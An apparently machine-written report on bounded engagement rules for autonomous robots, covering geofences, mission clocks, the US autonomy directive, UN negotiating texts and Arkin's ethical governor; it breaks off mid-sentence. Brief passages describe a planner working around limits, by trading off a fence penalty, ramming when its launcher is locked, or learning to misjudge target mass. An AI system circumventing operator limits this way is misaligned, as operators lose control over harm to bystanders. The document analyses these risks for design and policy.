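# Bounded engagement rules for autonomous robots: necessity, risk tolerance, fallback and deactivation

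## What a bounded engagement rule contains

A bounded engagement rule is an operator's instruction that permits an autonomous robot to act against a target or intruder only within set limits. It states when action is necessary, how much risk of unintended harm the operator accepts, which safer behaviour the robot falls back to, and when the robot switches itself off. The operator is the person who sets the rule, starts the robot and may intervene. Such rules matter for armed drones, robots that guard borders and buildings, and interceptors that catch or bring down intruding drones. Their closest model is the rules of engagement that armed forces issue to their own personnel.

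### Rules of engagement in armed forces

Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines rules of engagement as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The rules are not law themselves, but they must always stay within the laws of war. A textbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement*, gives an early example from Bunker Hill in 1775, where the American rebels were to hold fire until they saw the whites of their opponents' eyes. The chapter qualifies the example only by noting that the order was too clear and too brief to count as rules of engagement. However, the person holding the weapon could check the order's condition on the spot, a feature that any rule for a robot also needs.

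In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a baseline, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), much of which is secret. Commanders then adapt it to a region and a mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine levels of command at which the rules grow more detailed. A soldier may finally receive a pocket-sized card. In other countries, national authorities approve the rules, and in a joint operation the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations may do so. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide meant for any country's forces, explains that commanders may narrow the rules they receive but may not authorise their forces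 to exceed them.

How strict the rules should be is partly a political choice, and it is contested in the United States. According to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March 2026. Human Rights Watch objected the same day.

An individual rule permits, forbids or requires an action, and Cole and colleagues list many for drafters to choose from. Rule 12A forbids using force to protect people outside the military force. Rule 23C permits warning shots to compel compliance with certain instructions, and rule 31A requires visual identification of a target. Many of the rules contain a blank, marked SPECIFY, which the drafter fills with a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. A robot's rule needs the same blanks, most of which must be filled with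 numbers.

Countries differ on whether commanders may take actions that their rules of engagement don't mention. Under Cole and colleagues' scheme, a commander must assume that any such action is forbidden, except in self-defence. The American default is closer to the opposite. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless someone adds a restriction, though the top of the chain of command reserves some weapons and tactics for itself. A bounded engagement rule follows the restrictive scheme. Soldiers can use training and common sense in unforeseen cases, but a robot may have little of either, so it must treat anything its rule doesn't mention as forbidden. As a result, the robot will sometimes fail to act when its operator would have wanted it to.

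The *Operational Law Handbook* also describes a rule that can require force. US unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to defend their unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. A bounded engagement rule permits a robot to engage but never requires it to. It can only require restraint, such as breaking off or landing.

Military rules address people, even when the weapon is autonomous. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive's wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to Cole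 and colleagues, a commander who finds a rule unclear must immediately ask higher authority. An operator who has a machine apply part of a rule must settle such doubts beforehand or give the machine a safe way to wait for an answer.

### What counts as an engagement

The American definition of rules of engagement concerns combat with other forces. That is too narrow for a robot that guards a warehouse or an airfield, where the intruder may be a trespasser or a hobbyist's drone. In this report, an engagement is any action by the robot against a target or intruder that can cause harm and cannot be fully undone. This includes firing, ramming and capturing, but not following an intruder, shining a light on it or broadcasting a warning. Jamming a drone's radio link is also an engagement wherever losing the link could make the drone fall on somebody.

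"Robot" also needs a definition. The alternative term, "autonomous weapon", has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. This report uses the older and plainer definition in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), in which a robot is a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The same paper defines autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation, once someone has activated the machine. These definitions cover a fixed sentry with a swivelling turret as well as a drone, and they allow for a machine that navigates alone but leaves other decisions to a person.

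An older text of Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This covered both a robot that attacked the wrong target and one that attacked the right target but caused unacceptable harm to bystanders.

### The five parts in one example

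In this fictional example, a fenced airfield uses an interceptor drone that catches intruding drones in flight with a net fired from a launcher. Every number in the rule below is also fictional. The setting is realistic enough, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on an American memo meant to speed up the approval of weapons against drones.

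| Part of the rule | What the airfield's operator has set |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | Only inside the fence, from 22:00 to 05:00, against uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg, at most three engagements a night |
| Necessity condition | Only if the intruder ignores a warning and nothing milder would do |
| Risk tolerance | No capture if the chance of injuring a person exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
| Fallback | Otherwise break off and fly to a cleared holding area |
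| Deactivation conditions | Disarm and land on command, after 30 seconds without a radio link, or when the drone's position error exceeds 10 metres |

The *Operational Law Handbook* says American forces may use force because of what an opponent does or, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, because of what an opponent is. The airfield's rule requires both kinds of grounds: the intruder must be an uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg, and it must have ignored a warning. The rule therefore does not allow force against a small drone that turns back when warned.

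The risk tolerance counts only injuries to people. If the interceptor nets a police drone by mistake, that is an unintended engagement in the directive's older sense, but it does not count toward the 1 in 10,000. An operator who worries about such mistakes has to write a separate limit for them.

Fallback and deactivation both end an engagement. After falling back to the holding area, the interceptor may engage another intruder the same night, but once deactivated it cannot engage until a person restores it. A trigger is the measurable condition that starts either response, such as 30 seconds without a link.

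### Where each part acts in the robot

Lin and colleagues' phrase "senses, thinks and acts" summarizes a loop that a robot runs many times a second. The interceptor's loop has five stages.

1. Sensing. Radar and cameras register the intruder, a satellite receiver picks up timing signals, and a radio listens for the operator.
2. Estimate of the situation. Software combines these measurements into a best guess, with some uncertainty attached: where the interceptor is, where the intruder is heading, how heavy it is, whether anyone stands underneath.
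3. Planning. The planner compares courses of action, such as waiting, repeating the warning, closing in with the net or going home, and picks one.
4. Control. The controller turns the chosen course into commands for the motors and corrects for wind and drift.
5. Actuators. The motors turn and the net launcher fires. This changes the situation, and the sensors measure it afresh.

A rule can apply as early as the sensing stage of the loop. Cole and colleagues' identification rules let a commander require visual confirmation or a set combination of means, such as thermal imaging and a match with known flight paths. For a robot, such a rule specifies which measurements must agree before the software may label anything a target.

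The operating limits apply at several stages. The drone has no sensor that can weigh an intruder, so the weight limit depends on the software's estimate of mass from the intruder's size and flight. The fence can constrain the planner, so that it never considers a course leading outside, and it can also constrain the controller, so that it turns the drone back whatever the planner has chosen. The time limit needs a clock, and the limit of three engagements needs a counter that the planner cannot reset.

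The necessity condition belongs mainly to planning, because only the planner can compare the alternatives. A check later in the loop receives one proposed action and cannot judge whether a milder one would have worked. It can still confirm the parts of the condition that leave a record, such as whether the drone sent a warning and whether a set time passed.

To apply the risk tolerance, the planner compares the estimated probability of injury with 1 in 10,000. The interceptor has to repeat this comparison just before the launcher fires, because an intruder flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second and may move from above empty grass to above a mechanic in that time. Engineers can give this last check to a governor, a component between the planner and the actuators that blocks any action the rule does not permit.

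When a check fails, the fallback replaces the planner. The interceptor abandons the approach and follows a previously prepared route to the holding area. This is possible only if the controller and motors still work and the interceptor can estimate its position accurately enough to find the area.

Deactivation has two parts, disarming and landing. Disarming is nearly certain to succeed, because a switch at the very end of the loop can cut power to the net launcher even if all the software upstream has failed. Landing needs a working controller and depends on much of the machine, so the command "disarm and land" rightly puts disarming first.

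No check in the loop can be more reliable than the estimate it uses. If the software mistakes a light crewed aircraft for a drone, the interceptor will fire its net at the aircraft even if every later stage works perfectly.

### Limits, goals and where the rule sits

The airfield's operator has also given the interceptor a goal, which is to keep the runway clear of drones, but this goal is not part of the rule. Military practice makes the same distinction. Cole and colleagues write that rules of engagement do not assign missions or tasks, which come in separate orders. The planner can achieve a goal more or less well, but a limit rules out courses of action however well they would serve the goal.

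Designers can turn a limit into a trade-off without noticing. Suppose they score the planner by the danger of each intruder it removes and deduct 50 points for crossing the fence. The planner then gains by crossing to remove an intruder worth 60 points, so the fence is no longer a limit. Some rules are trade-offs on purpose. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so a larger advantage can justify more harm. Cole and colleagues note that a commander may set a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on any attack with foreseeable collateral damage. The airfield's 1 in 10,000 is a limit of this stricter type, because it stays the same however dangerous the intruder is.

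How engineers enforce the rule also matters. They can leave the planner's objective unchanged and add a governor or power switch that the planner cannot override, or they can build the robot so that its own objective respects the rule. Outside enforcement is easier to inspect, but it stops only the actions its designers anticipated. If they lock the net launcher, a planner whose only objective is a clear runway may ram the intruder instead, even though ramming is also an engagement and the rule forbids it in the same circumstances.

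People given rules by others can also rank the goal above the rules. Just Security cites *New York Times* reporting on American special forces in Afghanistan, some of whom came to believe that the good of completing the mission justified breaking rules. The parallel is loose because a planner has no sense of righteousness, but a system that ranks its goal above its limits can work around them without one. Alignment researchers use the term "corrigibility" for the opposite disposition, in which an agent lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting.

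Whether the airfield can rely on its rule depends on whether the operator can state it exactly, whether the robot can tell when it applies, and whether the robot will keep to it when breaking it would clear the runway sooner. "Under 25 kg" is exact, but a machine cannot yet compute whether "nothing milder would do". Cole and colleagues' model checklist for attacks is similarly uneven. It has eleven numbered steps, like a small program, but the tenth requires a judgement about whether the expected harm would be "excessive". Telling when a rule applies can also be difficult. The interceptor is to land when its position error exceeds 10 metres, but it can only estimate that error, and false satellite signals could make the estimate far too low.

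## Limits of place, time, target and number

Operating limits confine a robot to a place, a period, a kind of target and a number of engagements. At the airfield, these are the fence, the hours of 22:00 to 05:00, the 25 kg limit and the maximum of three engagements a night. The limits are written as exact values, but the robot's software compares each one with a measurement, so a measurement error shifts the limit the robot actually applies.

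### How a machine applies each limit

A geofence is a boundary that the software stores as a list of coordinates. Several times a second, the software tests whether the drone's estimated position lies inside it. A fast drone cannot stop on the line, so it has to turn back earlier, at a distance from the fence of

*m = e + vτ + v²/2a*

Here *e* is the largest position error the designers allow for, *v* is the speed towards the fence, *τ* is the delay before the motors respond, and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose the interceptor flies at 25 metres per second, responds in half a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a position error of up to 10 metres. It must start braking 85 metres inside the fence. If it flew at 10 metres per second instead, 25 metres would be enough.

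The position estimate usually comes from a satellite receiver. If the true error is 40 metres instead of 10, the interceptor can end up 30 metres outside the fence while its software still places it inside. Someone who transmits false satellite signals can shift the estimate much further. Cameras and motion sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the estimated position, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

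The operator also has to decide whether the fence confines only the interceptor or also the drone it catches. A drone netted 45 metres up takes about three seconds to fall. If it was flying at 20 metres per second, it could travel 60 metres sideways in that time, ignoring air resistance. A drone caught 40 metres inside the fence could therefore land on the road outside. To keep the falling drone inside the fence too, the software has to check where it would land, which requires estimating wind and drag as well as position.

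A mission clock ends the robot's permission to engage at a set time. Ordinary drift hardly matters, because a quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses only half a second in seven hours. Mistakes in setting the clock are more dangerous. If local summer time is one hour ahead of universal time and a programmer enters the airfield's hours as universal time, the interceptor stays armed until 06:00 local time, when the day shift may already be on the grass. A separate timer that disarms the launcher seven hours after arming would catch many such mistakes, but not this one, because the interceptor would also arm an hour late. The clock and the robot's position often depend on the same satellite receiver, so one false signal can widen the limits on both time and place.

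A target profile is a list of measurable features that an object must show before the software treats it as a permitted target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The operator approves a description, and anything that fits it becomes a possible target.

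The airfield's profile includes a mass limit, and the interceptor has to infer a drone's mass from its size. For drones of similar shape and density, mass grows with the cube of length. A camera that underestimates length by 10 per cent therefore underestimates mass by 27 per cent, so a 34 kg drone is estimated at 25 kg. Designers can compensate by comparing the upper end of the estimate with the limit, but the interceptor will then let some light drones go.

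An engagement counter records how often the robot has engaged and blocks the launcher when it reaches the maximum. If the software adds one only after a sensor confirms that the net has left, a failed sensor or a restart between the firing and the count allows an extra engagement. It is safer to add one in permanent memory before firing, even though a misfire then uses up an engagement. If the counter resets at midnight, an interceptor limited to three engagements per night can make three before midnight and three after. Giving two interceptors separate counters also doubles the limit. The simplest safeguard is to load only three nets, provided that nobody reloads the launcher before morning.

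### An intruder that crosses the fence

Suppose an intruder is 200 metres inside the fence and flies straight towards it at 20 metres per second. The interceptor follows 60 metres behind at 25 metres per second, with a net that reaches 10 metres. It has to gain 50 metres at 5 metres per second, which takes 10 seconds. It starts 260 metres from the fence and must start braking 85 metres from it, so it can chase for only 175 metres, or 7 seconds. A planner that compares the two times will not begin the chase.

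An intruder flying parallel to the fence when the interceptor sets off may also swing outwards just before the net comes within range. Under the airfield's rule, the interceptor then breaks off. Because it has not fired, the counter does not change, and it can try again if the intruder returns. Letting the robot finish any chase that it began inside the fence, on the grounds that the intruder has already ignored a warning, would allow the intruder's pilot to choose where the engagement takes place, and he could lead the interceptor over a busy road.

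If the operator takes ten seconds to answer a request for permission to continue, the intruder will have moved 200 metres, and the operator may be approving a capture over ground that nobody has checked. Once the net is fired, neither the operator nor the software can recall it. The interceptor must therefore check the predicted landing point against the fence one last time just before firing.

The same chase can also exceed the other limits. An approach that begins at 04:59:50 may end after 05:00, so the operator has to state whether the time limit covers the start of an engagement or its completion. As the camera gets closer, the estimated mass may rise from 22 kg to 27 kg. In each case the interceptor should break off, because an engagement that was permitted at the start may no longer be within the limits at the moment of firing.

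### American policy

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers this situation. The 2012 edition required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that weapons completed engagements in a timeframe consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that could not do so had to terminate the engagement or seek further input from its operator. The 2023 edition keeps that requirement and extends it to geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". An American interceptor that met the turning intruder would therefore have to break off the engagement or ask its operator for further input.

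The 2023 edition also weakens the standard of proof. The earlier text required testing and training to "ensure" that the weapon keeps to its limits, while the new text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, since no number of test flights can prove that a geofence will never fail. However, the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but states none. Its glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging.

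Narrow limits can also exempt a weapon from high-level review. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. These include weapons that defend an occupied installation against time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging objects, not people. If American forces ran the airfield, the interceptor might qualify. Commanders would then need specific approval to use it outside the exemption. A weapon that has gone through senior review needs a new review if its intended targets or surroundings change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

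The directive may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on 3 September. The department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

### The United Nations text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met under this treaty to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the draft it worked from. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers all four of the airfield's operating limits, while the American directive covers two of them directly.

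| Subject | U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The geographic area that commanders and operators intend | Limited geographical scope and a defined perimeter |
| Time | The timeframe they intend | Limited duration |
| Targets | No general limit, but the design must account for risks to non-targets | Limited types of target, and military objects only |
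| Number | No limit stated | Limited number of autonomous engagements |
| If the limits cannot be met | Terminate or obtain operator input | No provision |
| Changes made by the machine itself | No specific provision | No significant change of mission parameters without human intervention |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for operators | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both |

The December text's strictest provision prohibits using a weapon whose effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. Because this provision covers effects, a geofence that confined only the interceptor, and not the falling tangle, might not satisfy it. The specific limits are weaker because they appear in a list of measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control.

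One of these measures covers targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake "autonomously". Because the limit on number applies only to autonomous engagements, it would allow a fourth if a person approved it, whereas the airfield's rule forbids a fourth even with approval.

Under the next clause, the system must not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. An interceptor that raised its own mass limit from 25 kg to 40 kg would plainly breach this clause. An interceptor could also keep the 25 kg limit but learn to underestimate the mass of heavy drones, so that more drones qualify as targets. The clause does not settle whether this counts as such a modification. A later clause calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how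 a weapon identifies and selects targets, but such a review is of little use against a change that happens in flight.

Under the text, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" the weapon should contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A weapon that only deactivates itself on a timer would satisfy this wording, even if its operator could not switch it off earlier.

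The last of these measures confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. In its comments on the later draft report, the International Committee of the Red Cross went further, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, while a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location or use, and a sensor can rarely establish that it has become one.

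### What changed in 2026

In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and included it in the group's draft final report on 7 July, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He issued a revised draft on 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said when presenting the draft of 3 September that it used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He mentioned the change when discussing what appears to be the clause on mission parameters, where the December text had "significantly". The new word is of little help to an engineer, since it still does not specify how large a change the machine may make on its own. In den Bosch also removed a paragraph on manufacturing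 and related matters, because some states would not accept "shall" in it and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose. The description also distinguishes a group of targets that people have selected, such as a particular formation, from a class within which the system selects targets. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction. "Uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg" is a class, so the airfield's operator has not selected a target by entering that limit.

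At the same meeting, Türkiye said it understands the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Navigation is compatible with the airfield's rule, because the interceptor may choose any route inside the fence. Self-protection is harder to confine, because a robot that may fire whenever something threatens it has a second permission to engage. The operator would have to apply the same limits of place, target and number to that permission.

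The most disputed changes came on the final day. IANS, relaying the *Washington Post*, reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, as well as a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. It also relayed Human Rights Watch's finding that the final report had lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development. The words "predictable", "reliable", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December text, so negotiators presumably added them during 2026 and later removed them. The December text called for a human assessment of legal obligations but contained no explicit duty to check each target. It also mentioned design and development, and the loss of that reference directly affects operating limits, because a commander can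 order a unit not to fire more than three times but only a designer can build a counter that the planner cannot reset.

The report still requires human control and judgement, according to IANS. Human Rights Watch says it refers to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The report would therefore offer little guidance for robots that guard borders or airfields in peacetime.

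### Whether the limits should bind states

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed on "develop" instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News.

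Austria had argued for negotiations at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate wanted legal clarity and warned that many separate national interpretations could undermine existing law. He added that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the questions that remained after ten years of talks. Campaigners argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that governments should agree on rules before armed forces come to depend on the weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

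Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already fully applies to these weapons. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm in war. He accepted that people must control them, but wanted each state to choose how. Türkiye had already opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and Yeni Şafak reported that the United States opposed binding rules too.

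Both sides accept that existing law applies, but they disagree about whether general duties are enough. The duty to take feasible precautions may lead a careful commander to set a perimeter, a time limit and a maximum number of engagements, but it does not specifically require any of them. Russia's position leaves that choice to each state, so outsiders have no common list to check a weapon against. A binding list would solve this, although terms such as "limited duration" would still need figures that vary with the weapon and the place. The case for binding rules is therefore stronger for requiring limits that the machine cannot change than for fixing the size of those limits. Because the talks work by consensus, a few military powers can block even this narrower requirement.

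### Civil machines in the European Union

Binding rules of this kind already exist for some civil machines. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as driverless warehouse trucks and farm robots, and it could cover an unarmed wheeled robot that patrols the airfield's fence. It excludes weapons, as well as machinery specially built for military or police purposes.

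Under the regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function through which a person receives information and warnings from a distance. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and while the machine's protective devices work. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The patrol robot's supervisor could therefore stop it or send it to a safe position, but could not use the function to direct it at an intruder.

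The regulation is also stricter about machines that learn than the UN text is. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This wording covers the case that the UN clause leaves open, where the limit stays at 25 kg but the machine learns to misjudge what weighs 25 kg.

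## Turning a rule into constraints that a robot can check

A governor can enforce a rule only after someone has written it as conditions that software can evaluate. Each condition is true or false given the planner's proposed action and the robot's current estimate of the situation. Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, builds such conditions from permission alone. A prohibition is the absence of permission, and an obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it. For example, "the interceptor must land" means that it is not permitted to stay in the air.

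### The airfield's rule in logical form

The interceptor may fire its net only if all ten of these conditions are true:

1. The interceptor is inside the fence.
2. The caught drone would land inside the fence.
3. The time is 22:00 or later, or it is before 05:00.
4. The intruder is uncrewed.
5. The upper estimate of its mass is under 25 kg.
6. The counter shows fewer than three engagements tonight.
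7. The interceptor has sent a warning.
8. The intruder has ignored it.
9. Nothing milder would do.
10. The estimated chance of injuring a person is at most 1 in 10,000.

As a formula, this is

*permit(fire, s) = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c₁₀*

where *s* is the robot's estimate of the situation, *c₁* to *c₁₀* are the conditions, and ∧ means "and". The rule also contains two obligations. The interceptor must break off if it is approaching an intruder and any of the ten conditions becomes false. It must disarm and land if the operator commands it, if the radio link has been silent for 30 seconds, or if the position error exceeds 10 metres. Both obligations can apply at once, and the interceptor can't fly to the holding area while landing where it is. The operator therefore has to add that disarming and landing takes precedence.

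A small logical error can completely change the rule. The third condition contains an "or" because the permitted hours run past midnight. If a programmer writes "from 22:00 to 05:00" as "after 22:00 and before 05:00", no time of day satisfies the condition, so the interceptor will never fire.

Whether the operator writes a limit as a permission or as a prohibition also matters, but only when the robot does not know the relevant facts. Suppose the camera cannot tell whether the intruder carries a pilot. The fourth condition requires the software to establish that the intruder is uncrewed, so the interceptor holds its fire. If the operator had written "do not fire at a crewed aircraft" instead, the rule would not block the shot, because the software has no evidence of a pilot.

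The ninth condition is still only a placeholder, since a governor can check only that the planner has marked it true.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his students built a well-known "ethical governor" for armed robots, which examines every lethal action before the robot carries it out. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe bounds. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years.

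The 2009 prototype stores each constraint as a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, a description for people to read, and a logical form for the machine. For example, one record prohibits attacks on cultural property. Its logical form is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war go into a long-term memory, and the design requires a second person's authorisation to change them. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory.

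When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor goes through five steps.

1. It converts sensor data, the proposed action and mission information into assertions, such as "target within kill zone", and posts them in a shared store.
2. It fetches the active constraints from both memories and matches the assertions to the terms in their logical forms.
3. It tests the prohibitions. If any of them is true, it blocks the action.
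4. It tests the obligations. If none of them is true, it blocks the action as well.
5. It estimates whether the harm would be proportionate, and chooses a weapon and a release position.

When the governor blocks an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the planner so that the planner can search for an alternative. Meanwhile, the robot resumes its mission.

The fourth step makes withholding force the default. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is inadequate, and that a robot should use lethal force only where its mission rules oblige it to. Before the mission, the operator must read every such obligation and accept it by ticking a box, so that a person has taken responsibility for each ground on which the robot may fire. The airfield's rule also withholds force by default, since one false condition stops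 the net, but it imposes no duty to fire. Requiring positive grounds for force provides the safety. Making those grounds an obligation to fire adds little, and it stops the robot from letting a doubtful target go.

However, this default does not protect against missing information about what the robot must avoid. If a cemetery is missing from the map, the software makes no assertion about a landmark, so the prohibition stays false and an obligation to attack can still be true.

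Arkin also designed two ways for people to overrule the governor, which he described to Communications of the ACM. One is like a big red button that stops the robot from shooting. The other lets people insist on an attack that the governor has blocked. The software first displays the reason for the block, then two people must sign off, and military lawyers receive a message for later review. The airfield's rule has no override of the second kind.

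### How the governor estimates proportionality

The governor starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards those that would break a prohibition. It then scores the remaining positions by expected casualties and damage to buildings, and compares the lowest score with the limit given in a table.

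The table ranks military necessity, meaning the importance of the target, on five levels. The governor accepts no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the expected collateral damage is too high, or if no position remains, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapons are left to try, it blocks the attack.

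This procedure does not always find the least harmful attack, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable under the table. In the prototype's hypothetical data, a 500-pound bomb is 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and can harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile is 20 per cent effective and can harm them within 20 feet. If the bomb passes, the governor does not check the missile. The table also makes the risk tolerance a trade-off, whereas the airfield's limit is fixed.

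### What the simulated scenarios showed

Arkin's group demonstrated the prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulated aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two bombs. The group set the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy it had identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral at a cemetery inside a zone where the aircraft may attack. Because a cemetery counts as a landmark, the governor matches "near a cultural landmark" to the prohibition on attacking cultural property and blocks the attack.

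The other scenario places an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applies at first, and a mission rule requires the aircraft to attack convoys. The governor then finds a position from which the aircraft can bomb the convoy while sparing both buildings. The attack might still kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits it because the convoy is important enough to allow limited collateral damage and no available position eliminates the danger to non-combatants.

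These scenarios show that software can apply prohibitions, obligations and a harm estimate in a fixed order and report which constraint stopped it. They give no evidence that a robot could obtain the facts it needs, because in both scenarios the aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly. The design compares the certainty of each identification with a threshold, but Arkin's group left the method of combining evidence for later work. The group stated that accurate identification was a major assumption, and the weapon data and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. If the vehicle had been a minibus instead of a taxi, and the sensors had missed it, the governor would have approved the same bomb.

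Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the system. He told the magazine that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback". People still disagree about whether any robot could obey the laws of war.

### Planning a response to every violation

When Arkin's governor blocks an action, the planner has to find another. A team at the Naval Postgraduate School developed a method, with underwater vehicles in mind, that has the operator choose the next action before the mission starts. The method divides a mission into goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or the imminent violation of a constraint, and the operator specifies what the vehicle does next in each case.

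In the team's example, a vehicle searches area A, takes a water sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle in area C and returns to base. Some constraints apply to the whole mission, such as keeping the navigation error within acceptable limits. Others apply only to certain goals. For example, until it heads home, the vehicle must stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. If it is about to break a constraint while searching area A, it skips the sample and area B and goes to area C. If it is about to break one there, it returns to base.

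The operator can rehearse the mission on a computer by playing the part of the vehicle. The program gives a goal, the operator answers "succeed", "fail" or "constraint", and the program gives the next goal. With five goals and three outcomes each, there are at most 3⁵, or 243, sequences, so an operator could try them all. The orders for the example are 28 lines of code. The team also wrote a formal vocabulary that lets software check whether a set of orders, including its constraints, is complete.

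The airfield's orders could use the same structure, which would make the fallback explicit. When told to "catch the intruder", the robot would start a new patrol if it succeeded, try again if the net missed and the counter allowed another attempt, and go to the holding area if a condition became false.

The team saw no need for a separate AI "ethical controller", which it expected to integrate badly with other software and cause second-guessing. This objection applies better to an opaque, learned controller than to Arkin's governor, whose constraints people can read. Both methods have the weakness that the robot must notice when it is about to break a constraint. The underwater vehicle's rehearsal cannot test this, because the operator supplies the answer.

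### Rules about time

Some parts of a rule concern a stretch of time, which a check of the present moment cannot cover. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. In a version with time limits, the airfield's rule about a lost link becomes

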